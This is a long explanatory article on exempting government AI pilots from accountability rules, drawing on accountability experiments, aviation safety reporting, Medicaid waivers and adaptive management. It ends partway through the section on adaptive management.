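# Protected experimentation spaces for government AI and how they fail

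## What it means to shield a government pilot from accountability

A protected experimentation space frees a government pilot from some rule, review or penalty that would normally apply, so that officials can try things and learn. A pilot uses a system on a limited scale and for a limited time to inform a decision on wider use. Governments have long piloted new benefits, policing methods and computer systems, and many of their current pilots involve artificial intelligence (AI). The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives examples ranging from flagging suspicious claims and sorting correspondence to facial recognition at passport gates.

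Officials who launch a government AI system usually have to assess its risks beforehand, tell the public about it, follow procurement rules when buying it, answer to regulators and defend its decisions in court. Supporters of protected spaces say these duties suit finished systems but stifle new ones before anyone has learned from them. Critics reply that these duties are how people find out that a system is doing harm. The dispute matters most in benefits, policing and medical care, because the people affected rarely chose to take part and often cannot go elsewhere.

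### Five shields

In an interview with Beck (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described accountability as "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules". A government shields a pilot when it lifts a specific rule, review, disclosure duty or penalty for that pilot. Shields come in five main kinds, and one pilot may have several.

| Shield | What it lifts | What officials gain | What they may miss |
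|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Risk assessment or sign-off before launch | An earlier start | Faults visible on paper, such as a missing legal basis |
| Disclosure | Public registers, impact statements, requests for documents | Room to fail quietly | Complaints from people who do not know that the system exists |
| Spending and procurement | Business cases, open tenders, budget controls | Quick purchases and changes of supplier | Poor value, or dependence on one supplier |
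| Penalties | Fines or discipline for breaches | Less fear of admitting mistakes | Pressure to fix a known fault |
| Court review | Lawsuits and appeals that can overturn decisions or halt the system | Freedom from delay by litigation | A ruling that the whole scheme is unlawful |

Real arrangements tend to shield pilots from only some forms of accountability. US federal agencies can exempt some AI pilots from the risk checks that otherwise apply to AI with significant effects on rights or safety. The EU's AI Act exempts sandbox participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith.

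Even the National Audit Office, whose job is to check value for money, supports part of the case for a spending shield. It calls it "a major flaw" to judge experiments by the value-for-money tests that suit mature technology, since experiments take longer and fail more often. It still expects a department to know how it will decide whether to stop, scale or redesign a pilot. It also warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. These systems are shielded without anyone having decided to shield them, because staff still call them pilots and the checks for a live service never start.

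Lifting penalties leaves some accountability in place. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied how Danish administrative leaders (N = 761) made decisions when they had to account for themselves to bodies that could not punish them. A mix of external incentives and concern for the relationship with the overseer explained their decisions. An official who doesn't fear a fine may therefore still care what the regulator thinks, provided there is a regulator who asks for an account.

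### Pilots, waivers, sandboxes and public betas

People often use "pilot", "waiver" and "public beta" interchangeably. "Pilot" describes a project's size, duration and purpose. It doesn't imply an exemption, since a pilot can run under all the normal rules. A waiver is the legal act that lifts a rule, and it can also cover a permanent programme. A public beta is a service that anyone may use while its developers are still changing it. Calling a service a beta warns users to expect faults, but it doesn't limit the number of users or change anyone's legal duties.

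A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a product and may relax some rules or penalties during the test. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes sandboxes as the most institutionalised form of regulatory experimentation and cites a count of more than 60 worldwide for AI, data and technology by February 2025. Unlike a simple waiver, a sandbox has someone outside the project monitoring the test while the rules are relaxed. However, the OECD reports that regulators often lack the technical skill to supervise complex AI, that the effects of sandboxes are hard to measure, and that even Korea, with long experience, struggles to turn results into better rules.

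Sandboxes were first designed for private firms, with the state as the outside supervisor. When a ministry tests its own system, the state runs the trial, writes the exemption and often judges the result. Benefit claimants also can't leave the way a financial start-up's customers can, because there is no other welfare office to go to.

### Two rival predictions

The argument for shielding pilots starts from officials' wish to avoid blame, which Hood's *The Blame Game* finds at every level of government. Hood describes three kinds of tactics. Presentational strategies use spin and excuses. Agency strategies move responsibility to someone else, such as a contractor. Policy strategies change the work itself, so that officials choose whatever course is easiest to defend. A reviewer for the LSE described the resulting handling of risk as "often inflexible and unintelligent". Applied to pilots,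 the theory predicts that officials who fear blame will run few trials and describe the failed ones as successes.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. In two studies by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Livnat-lerer and Kogut, one of them with real money, participants expected someone else to judge their choice once the outcome was known, so they took the less risky option. Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, whose research on public managers is covered in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, argue that bad results draw more attention than good ones, so officials learn to avoid low scores and stop trying for high ones.

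Blame avoidance can also weaken disclosure duties. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, examined six British systems of risk regulation and found that only half had come under substantial pressure to be more open. The systems' responses varied, but the overall pattern was consistent with organisations trying to prevent blame. Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, identified ways in which blame avoidance can keep a transparency rule from having its intended effect. A public register full of empty phrases would be an example.

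This gives the candour prediction: shielding speeds learning, because officials who need not fear blame will try more and hide less.

The opposing argument, which gives the detection prediction, is that shielding slows learning because it cuts the channels through which faults come to light. A claimant whose benefit an algorithm wrongly stops knows about it that day, but the agency sees a closed case, which may even count as a saving. The agency learns of the error through complaints, appeals, press reports, audits and lawsuits, and a lawsuit can also force out documents that the agency would never have published. Hood himself holds that blame is not all bad, since it can help to establish who was responsible.

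The effect of shielding a pilot could depend on which form of accountability is removed. Fear affects what officials try and what they admit, while complaints and lawsuits affect which problems they hear about. Lifting fines might well make officials more candid while leaving every complaint route open. Lifting court review closes one of those routes, and it is hard to see how it would make a junior analyst more willing to report an error.

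The two predictions imply different histories for a real pilot. If the candour prediction is right, staff in shielded pilots should report faults to their superiors early, and agencies should change or stop systems on their own evidence and publish the failures. If the detection prediction is right, claimants, journalists, auditors or judges should find the faults first, and only after the system has grown. If an agency's staff knew of a fault and concealed it despite the shield, that would be strong evidence against the candour prediction. Famous cases will tend to favour the detection prediction, though, because scandals lead to inquiries and court records, while pilots that fail quietly and end early leave few records.

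### What experiments on accountability have found

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, which means justifying how one reached a decision regardless of its result, from outcome accountability, which means answering for the result regardless of the quality of the decision. Risk assessments impose process accountability, while savings targets impose outcome accountability. Most of the five shields lift process requirements, so a pilot that skips its reviews but still has to show savings faces close to pure outcome accountability.

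Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments up to that date and found that accountability can weaken biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views are unknown to them and who is well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. Tetlock later told Beck that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability have this effect.

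*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguished three responses to accountability. People who have not yet committed themselves drift towards their audience's view if they know it, and think the problem through in a more complex way if they don't. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they did. If this carries over to government, a review before launch reaches officials while they can still change their minds, but a review after a minister has announced the savings mostly produces justifications. An exemption from prior approval would then remove scrutiny when it does the most good.

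In laboratory studies, process accountability has mostly worked better than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists its benefits as better-calibrated probability judgements, a more thorough search for information and less willingness to keep putting money into a losing investment. The last result bears most directly on failing pilots, but it is shaky because two later experiments with closely matched materials found no effect of either kind of accountability. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) likewise found no effect of either kind on loss aversion in two experiments.

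Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to organisations. Participants usually did not know which procedure the experimenter considered good, so they thought broadly to be safe. Officials know exactly which form to fill in, and can follow a poor procedure faithfully and cite it as an excuse. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, saw something similar in a simulated copy meeting with real advertising staff, where accountability sometimes led them to stress what their constituencies would find acceptable over what was most accurate.

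*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest direct test, which used a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All of them took the same 90-minute training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The outcome group was scored on accuracy alone. The process group was scored on good practice, half based on habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The hybrid group received both scores, equally weighted.

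Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and a forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores 0.125. The pooled forecasts of the outcome group averaged 0.28, those of the hybrid group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. Among individuals the difference was slight, and on a second measure of accuracy there was no significant overall difference. Process accountability was better at spreading knowledge. Reading a process forecaster's comment led the reader to revise a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These revisions improved the forecast 85% of the time, regardless of who wrote the comment.

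Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and the unaccountable forecasters did much worse, scoring 0.41 against 0.28. This comparison bears most directly on shielding, but it is the weakest part of the study. The unaccountable forecasters joined through press coverage, used a separate platform and had no training, and the researchers say the groups were not well matched.

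This result may not apply to government pilots, because agencies can get feedback much more slowly. Forecasters in the outcome group learned about three times a month whether they had been right. An agency may wait years to learn that it wrongly cut off a benefit, and it may never learn if the claimant gives up. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback, as is the case in much of government.

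*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pools nine experiments and finds that neither outcome nor process accountability works better overall. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because only three experiments involved simple tasks, the results varied enormously within each group, and the table of studies gives one experiment exactly the same participant numbers as the forecasting tournament, which looks like an error.

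In the widest survey, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) gathered 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They report that accountability has many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but caution that the findings do not always transfer to public administration. This is because 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used students, according to figures that *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) takes from the same survey. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide.

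That 2022 paper also reports a test of professional regulators, who were given an ambiguous case with conflicting information. Those who expected to explain themselves took more time, recalled the facts better and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. Answering to several overseers at once is less beneficial. *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022), which reports an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators, found that conflicting demands affected procrastination and requests for help more than the number of overseers did.

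None of these experiments tested an exemption for a government pilot. They offer little support for removing accountability outright, and stronger support for changing its form by making fewer contradictory demands, asking questions before launch, and scoring results where they come back quickly.

### What 300 clean cases rule out

Suppose a pilot handles 300 cases and nobody suffers serious harm. If the true harm rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so this rate is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

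If a pilot handles 300 cases without serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is about 1%, at 95% confidence. A system that seriously harms one person in a hundred would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing a pilot of that size without seriously harming anyone, and it would seriously harm 10,000 people if extended to a million. The 1% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without serious harm.

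The rule also works only if someone notices every harm. If only a fraction d of harms is noticed, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). When one harm in ten is noticed, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with a harm rate as high as 10%. A disclosure shield can therefore make a pilot's record look cleaner while making it weaker evidence.

Even a complete record of the harms in a pilot will usually make the system look safer than it will be in later use, because the conditions differ. Volunteers tend to be more confident and better able to spot a mistake than the people who come later, and staff pay extra attention to a new tool. If a system errs in 2% of cases and careful staff catch nine errors in ten, 0.2% of people are harmed. If busier staff catch only half the errors, the same software harms 1%.

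Pilots also tend to begin with easy cases. The National Audit Office recommends starting with small, low-risk uses, which is sound advice for limiting damage, but such pilots provide little evidence about hard cases. Suppose that the harm rate is 0.2% in easy cases and 5% in hard ones, and that a fifth of all cases are hard. A pilot limited to easy cases would show a harm rate of 0.2%, but the rate in national use would be 1.16%, nearly six times as high. The OECD describes a real example from a cross-border testing scheme in Singapore, in which a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin.

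### How many people a faulty system harms before it stops

The number of people a faulty system harms equals the number of cases it handles per week, times the share of those cases that harm someone, times the number of weeks it runs before someone detects the fault and stops it.

| Scenario | Cases per week | Harm rate | Weeks until halt | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
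| Ten times the cases | 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| A tenth of the harm rate | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Halt after two weeks | 1,000 | 1% | 2 | 20 |
| Halt after two years | 1,000 | 1% | 104 | 1,040 |
| Ten times the cases, halt after two years | 10,000 | 1% | 104 | 10,400 |

The effect of shielding a pilot depends on which check is removed. Without prior approval, a system may start with a higher harm rate because nobody caught the obvious faults. Without spending controls, it can grow faster. Removing disclosure, penalties or court review mainly lets harm continue for more weeks.

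Those weeks include the time it takes to detect the harm and the time it takes to stop the pilot. If one harmed person in 50 complains in a way that reaches somebody able to act, the system will on average have harmed 50 people by the time of the first such complaint. If managers want 20 complaints before they believe there is a pattern, the average rises to 1,000. These figures don't depend on the harm rate or the number of cases per week, though a bigger pilot reaches them sooner. After detection, both matter a great deal, because each week spent arguing about whether to stop harms another 10 people at the starting point in the table, and 100 in a pilot ten times the size.

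A scale cap is a fixed limit on how many people, places or decisions a pilot may cover, and it contains harm even if nobody notices the fault. With a cap of 5,000 cases and a harm rate of 1%, the expected number of people harmed is at most 50.

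## Experimentalist governance, which trades discretion for reporting

Experimentalist governance is meant to get faults noticed sooner, whereas a scale cap limits the harm they cause. A central authority lets local bodies decide how to pursue the goals. In return, they report their results, compare them with their peers' and help revise the goals regularly. This is the most developed theory of why officials should sometimes depart from fixed rules to learn, but an agency seeking an exemption could easily adopt the discretion without the reporting.

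In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, the legal scholars Dorf and Sabel (1998) start from the problem that American public affairs are too varied and change too fast for any law to settle most cases in advance. They would let local governments set goals and choose how to reach them, while regional and national bodies require those governments to share what they learn with others facing similar problems. They saw this arrangement emerging in fields as different as nuclear safety, community policing, weapons procurement and child protection. Under their scheme, courts would decide whether an agency has done its duty to collect and spread the information.

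### The cycle, step by step

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found the same pattern across much of EU regulation and divided it into four elements. The Water Framework Directive of 2000, one of their main examples, shows how the elements fit together.

1. **Provisional goals.** Member states and EU institutions agree on a broad aim and on ways to measure progress. The directive replaced seven detailed laws with a requirement that waters reach "good status" by 2015. That covered ecology as well as chemistry, but the directive left the methods and threshold values to be worked out along the way.
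2. **Local discretion.** National ministries, regulators and their partners pursue the aim as they see fit.
3. **Reporting and peer review.** In return, they report regularly on the agreed measures and defend their results beside those of others who tried something else. For water, the national officials in charge set up an informal forum for sharing information in May 2001, although the directive had not called for one.
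4. **Revision.** The participants change the goals, the measures and the procedures in the light of what they have learned, and they bring in newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable. Then the cycle starts again.

Sabel and Zeitlin define these elements as functions rather than institutions, so one committee may perform several of them, or several bodies may share one. This makes the list a convenient test for a government pilot. An agency that gets an exemption, tries a system in one office and writes its own closing report has local discretion, but it has nobody to compare itself with, and no one outside the agency can use the results to change the rules.

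Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, defend the approach against a rival school that prefers market-like tools and minimal administrative discretion. They criticize that school for paying too little attention to learning and to "weak signals" of risk and opportunity. A single odd complaint about a benefit decision would be a weak signal, because it proves little alone but may be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands.

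### A duty to explain in place of a duty to obey

Under conventional accountability, a legislature sets a goal, an agency carries it out and somebody checks the agency's conduct against its instructions. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this works only if someone knows the goal precisely enough to give instructions and to recognise when others have followed them. When people discover what the problem is only by working on it, the rule is supposed to change as they learn, so comparing conduct with the rule no longer shows whether anyone behaved well.

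Sabel and Zeitlin's replacement, which they call dynamic accountability, comes from a study of EU policy implementation by Nicolaides and colleagues. Officials get discretion, but they must show how they considered a decision's effects on other people, explain the decision sufficiently and remain open to challenge in court. Preferably, their peers should also review their decisions periodically, because only peers know enough to judge the explanations.

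This is a demanding regime, and it supports only some of the five shields. Lifting a detailed rule about how to run a project fits the theory well, but lifting disclosure requirements or court review doesn't, because explanation and legal challenge replace the rule. An agency that drops its prior risk assessment would still have to tell someone which people the system might hurt.

Laboratory evidence on accountability partly supports this design. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability is most useful when the audience is informed and its views are unknown. A good peer reviewer is informed, but officials who meet the same counterparts several times a year soon learn what those counterparts like to hear.

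### The penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin concede that participants in peer review can ignore its recommendations, take part only for show or doctor the information they supply. The proposed remedy is a penalty default, an unattractive fallback that takes effect if the parties fail to cooperate.

The idea comes from the contract scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Suppose the law makes a seller who breaks a contract liable only for losses the seller could have foreseen. A buyer who would lose an unusual amount from a late delivery now has a reason to tell the seller beforehand, since otherwise the buyer bears the extra loss. Even if most parties would have preferred full liability, the narrower rule is useful because it leads the buyer to share information they would have kept back, which the two sides can then bargain over.

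Regulators can use the same device on a larger scale. In the Florence Electricity Forum, where governments and companies worked out rules for the EU's electricity market, the European Commission periodically threatened to use its powers over mergers, cartels and state aid against parties that held up the talks. The threat worked especially well on charges for sending power across borders, where everyone feared what the Commission might impose. Competition law could not have produced the Forum's detailed rules, since it works case by case and after the event. Sabel and Zeitlin consider this limitation essential to the mechanism, because the parties cooperate to avoid an official alternative that would be unworkable for all of them.

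A penalty default for a government pilot might end the exemption and restore every ordinary rule at once unless the agency publishes its error data by a fixed date. It is hard to find someone willing to enforce this. A ministry that has exempted its own project would be punishing itself, unlike the Commission, which could impose harsh consequences on the electricity companies without bearing them itself.

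It is less clear whether the cycle continues once it has started. On Sabel and Zeitlin's account, it should last as long as the participants are unsure of the best solution and still fear the fallback. If one approach proves clearly better, they have less reason to keep comparing and more reason to write it into an ordinary rule. Rangoni, in *Regulatory Governance of Economic Policies in the EU*, examines energy regulation, the Florence Forum's field, as a case of such governance. According to the summary at European Sources Online, the case studies that Sabel and Zeitlin collected in a 2010 volume show frequent turns to experimentalist governance but "leave open the possibility of reversion to more familiar types of governance".

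In *Experimentalist Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), who advocate the approach, consider it particularly well suited to matters that cross borders, where no sovereign can set common goals and local conditions differ too much for uniform rules. A national benefits agency fits that description poorly because it answers to a sovereign and its claimants are supposed to get the same treatment wherever they live.

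### Aviation safety reporting, where the bargain held

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States shows how a government can lift penalties to obtain information while keeping its rules. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, outside Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators learned that a United crew had misread the same clearance six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

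The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations, launched a safety reporting programme in 1975, but hardly anyone used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to distrust, since pilots and controllers believed the agency had manipulated or withheld the data they gave it for an earlier study. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports as an "honest broker", and reporting rose about tenfold.

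The first of the two current protections is confidentiality. The FAA's current rules, in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), forbid the agency to use a report in any enforcement action, and NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. NASA date-stamps the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.

The other protection covers a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers by some other route, such as a controller's complaint. The FAA may still investigate and record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

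- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that a written report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the time when the pilot knew or should have known of it.

The returned strip serves as that proof. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It also sends both kinds to the FAA, and the reporter's name stays attached in every case.

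The original deal was much more generous, and the history of its narrowing bears directly on how wide a shield needs to be.

| | 1976 to 1979 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes the penalty | Everyone involved, once anyone reports | Only a person who can prove having reported |
| Earlier violations | No bar | A finding in the past five years removes the protection |
| FAA investigation | Ends when a report turns up | Continues, and may end in a recorded violation |

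In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver of penalties and keep only the confidentiality. He told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, the congressman overseeing the agency, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its own 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed, and he blamed FAA equipment or procedures for another 40%. The two sides settled on the narrower waiver.

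Bond risked a collapse in reporting like the one that ended an earlier scheme. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft. It withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the agency gave up the scheme because it was receiving too few to be useful. Narrowing the waiver in 1979 had no such effect. NASA received about 400 reports a month early on, and its *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the 2023 monthly average at 8,841. Some of that growth is unrelated to immunity, because airlines now forward reports in bulk from their internal programmes. Still, people kept reporting after they lost blanket immunity, which suggests that limited protection with clear exclusions can be enough.

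#### Did the reports change anything?

Some reports to NASA clearly led to safety changes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night who was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, grew worried about the terrain and had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the local procedures. Other reports led an airport to resurface a dangerously slick runway and chart makers to correct out-of-date information. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits the reports with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distractions during critical phases of flight.

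The response to the alerts is less impressive. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to those who can. Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counted 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015, of which 939 drew a reply. In 21% of the replies the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 11% had started to. So about 300 alerts, or 14% of those sent, demonstrably prompted action. The true share may be higher, since some recipients may have acted without replying. Another 22% of the replies disputed the facts, and 15% came from recipients who had begun to act before the alert arrived.

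In 1979 the FAA's regional directors unanimously told Bond that they had learned nothing significant from the reports. The airline and pilot groups that praised the system had an interest in keeping the waiver. NASA concedes that prevented accidents are "unknowable". The case for the system therefore rests on particular hazards that people reported and others then removed, not on a measured fall in accidents.

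The midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025 shows the limits of reporting. It involved an army helicopter and a passenger jet, and killed all 67 people aboard. Investigators later found 15,214 cases of airliners and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had not analysed such data sufficiently or acted in time, and had ignored warnings from local controllers.

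Testimony to the board suggests two reasons. According to the Washington Examiner, the FAA missed the pattern because it reviewed each encounter separately to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Staff in its air traffic arm also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports "because it made the facility look bad". Waiving fines does not protect staff from managers who resent bad news. This finding is a problem for the candour prediction because it comes from the industry that has done most to make reporting safe.

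Aviation also has advantages that most government pilot projects lack. The person who reports a near miss usually saw it happen, and flight crews have a strong personal reason to care because they would die in the same crash as their passengers. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation from a computer may never find out, and runs no physical risk. An airline pilot who reports an honest mistake gets relief from a penalty while every rule of flight stays in force, whereas an agency that skips a risk assessment has set aside the rule itself and may have promised no information in exchange.

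### Medicaid waivers, where the reports came late or not at all

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, under federal rules. Section 1115 of the Social Security Act lets the federal health secretary approve "demonstrations", in which states test new ways of providing coverage or care. In principle, this is close to the experimentalist bargain, in which states get discretion and everyone else can learn from the evaluations.

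The demonstrations long ago outgrew what would normally be called a trial. They accounted for about a third of federal Medicaid spending in the 2015 financial year, or more than $100 billion, according to a presentation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, in MACPAC's *Panel Discussion on Section 1115 Waiver Evaluations* (2018). By November 2016 nearly three-quarters of states ran at least part of their Medicaid programme through them.

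GAO's *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018) found that the federal government had not required complete and timely evaluations from the states, so conclusive results were not available. Massachusetts was supposed to find out whether up to $690 million in incentive payments to seven hospitals improved care and lowered costs, but after five years its evaluation reports contained no conclusion on either point. KFF Health News reported that some states took up to seven years from the start of an experiment to finish an evaluation.

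Federal officials did little better with their own studies. In 2014 they began a large evaluation across several states, then cut its scope considerably, partly because the states were slow to hand over data. They also failed to publish results promptly, so states planning similar schemes could not learn from those that had already tried them. GAO was unsure when the remaining findings would be available.

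Section 1115 provided ample discretion but very little of the comparison and revision that the four-step cycle calls for. Federal officials could have made funding depend on usable results, which was the obvious penalty default, but in practice a state that delivered weak evidence had little reason to expect its demonstration to end.

### Arkansas's work requirement

In early 2018 the federal government began approving demonstrations that made Medicaid coverage depend on work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the change, argued in its *GAO* commentary that the GAO's findings on weak evaluation were more worrying because the change was so radical.

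Arkansas was the first state to take coverage away under such a rule. From June 2018 it required some adults, beginning with those aged 30 to 49, to complete 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. At first they had to report their hours through a website. Anyone who fell short in any three months lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of December.

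Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and in three comparison states before and after the rule began. Their 2019 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that more people in the affected age group had become uninsured, with no significant rise in employment. More than 95% of the people subject to the rule already did enough to satisfy it or should have qualified for an exemption. Many of those who lost coverage therefore probably lost it because they had not reported their work or their exemption.

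The agency could not easily have learned this from its own records, because an enrollee who reported no hours looks the same on a caseworker's screen whether they are idle or have a full-time job but no internet connection.

In March 2019, about nine months after the rule took effect, a federal judge stopped the experiment in a case brought by Medicaid recipients. The judge set aside the approval because the health secretary had not properly considered whether the project would help Arkansas provide medical coverage, a central purpose of Medicaid. An appeals court agreed in February 2020. Congress nevertheless wrote an 80-hour requirement for many adults into national law in July 2025, generally starting in January 2027.

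Outside researchers and recipients who could sue exposed the fault, as the detection prediction suggests, and the lawsuit ended the harm long before a typical section 1115 evaluation would have appeared. But the evidence did not decide what happened next. People who want different things from a policy can still disagree after a disappointing result, and some supporters of work requirements consider work a fair condition for public help whether or not the rule raises employment.

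### Super's critique and the experimentalists' answer

The law professor David Super had predicted such trouble a decade earlier. *Laboratories of Destitution* (Super, 2008) argues that American antipoverty law had followed the main principles of experimentalism since the 1960s, long before anyone named the movement, and that the results were bad. In Super's view, decentralisation, privatisation and case-by-case problem-solving in place of individual rights all contributed to poor people's suffering during and after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Super attributes almost all the field's progress to central policymaking with no experimentalist element.

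Super attributes the failure to experimentalist assumptions that do not hold in antipoverty law. Experimentalists assume that people agree on what the problem is and on whether government should act, that reliable measures of success exist, that there is time to learn, and that deliberation places little burden on participants. Somebody must also spend political capital to set up the system. Super doubts that other fields meet these conditions either.

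Arkansas fits several items on that list. The parties disagreed about the policy's purpose, and the numbers could mislead, since a shrinking caseload looks like success to anyone who wants lower spending. Time was also short, because a person with diabetes who loses insurance cannot wait for the next round of peer review. Taking part in deliberation is also harder for a poor family, which has to find time and transport to attend a hearing, than for a hospital chain's lobbyist, who attends as part of the job.

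Bell, Taverna and colleagues (2018) extend the criticism to cash assistance for poor families in *Laboratories of Suffering*. They argue that experimentalism requires a working democracy, and that antipoverty scholars should attend to this requirement. Without such a democracy, the people a state experiments on have little say in whether the experiment continues.

Defenders of experimentalism can point to Sabel and Simon's definition, in which the centre grants broad discretion but must also measure and assess local performance in ways that lead to continuous learning and revised standards. By that definition, section 1115 as the GAO found it was mostly plain delegation, so its failure is little evidence of what happens when a government grants discretion and also enforces assessment. Some evidence suggests that better evaluation was possible. Joan Alker, a health policy researcher at Georgetown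 University, called the existing evaluations inadequate but told KFF Health News that Michigan and Iowa were doing good work.

This answer is reasonable, but it can excuse too much. If every failed scheme is judged not truly experimentalist, no evidence could count against the theory. Super also makes a more damaging claim, that in welfare the reporting tends to stop for reasons that better design won't remove. Pilots and controllers had strong organisations that could refuse to cooperate until the FAA offered terms they trusted, and a congressional subcommittee took their side when Bond tried to change those terms. Medicaid recipients had no comparable power to insist on good evaluations, and what leverage they had came from the right to sue.

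## Adaptive management in forest, river and wildlife agencies

A lawsuit in Arkansas ended an experiment whose faults the agency could not easily see in its own records. Officials in American forest, river and wildlife agencies often cite fear of lawsuits as a reason for not experimenting at all. These agencies have spent decades trying to practise adaptive management, which means running environmental policy as a series of monitored experiments and changing the policy in response to the results.

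The ecologist C.S. Holling and colleagues set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed it in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Holling's group objected to the usual practice of predicting all of a project's effects beforehand and then deciding once. They thought ecosystems were too changeable for that, and wanted managers to decide provisionally, measure the results and adjust. A single agency with one river can practise adaptive management, whereas experimentalist governance needs many local bodies to compare.

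### Actions chosen to separate rival explanations

An adaptive manager starts with several models of how the system works, all of which fit the past data. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) gives an example from British Columbia, where the survival of hatchery-bred coho and chinook salmon at sea had been falling since the mid-1970s. Crowding might have been the cause, since hatcheries had released more fish over those years, but ocean temperatures and currents had also changed. Because these changes happened together, a model based on either crowding or ocean conditions could reproduce the decline.

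The next step is to find an action for which the models predict different results. Releasing fewer young salmon should raise the survival rate if crowding is the cause, but if the ocean is the cause, it should leave survival unchanged and reduce the catch. Managers could cut releases for some years, count the survivors, and revise the hatchery programme to fit whichever model then seems more likely. Walters estimated that such a test would cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in lost catches.

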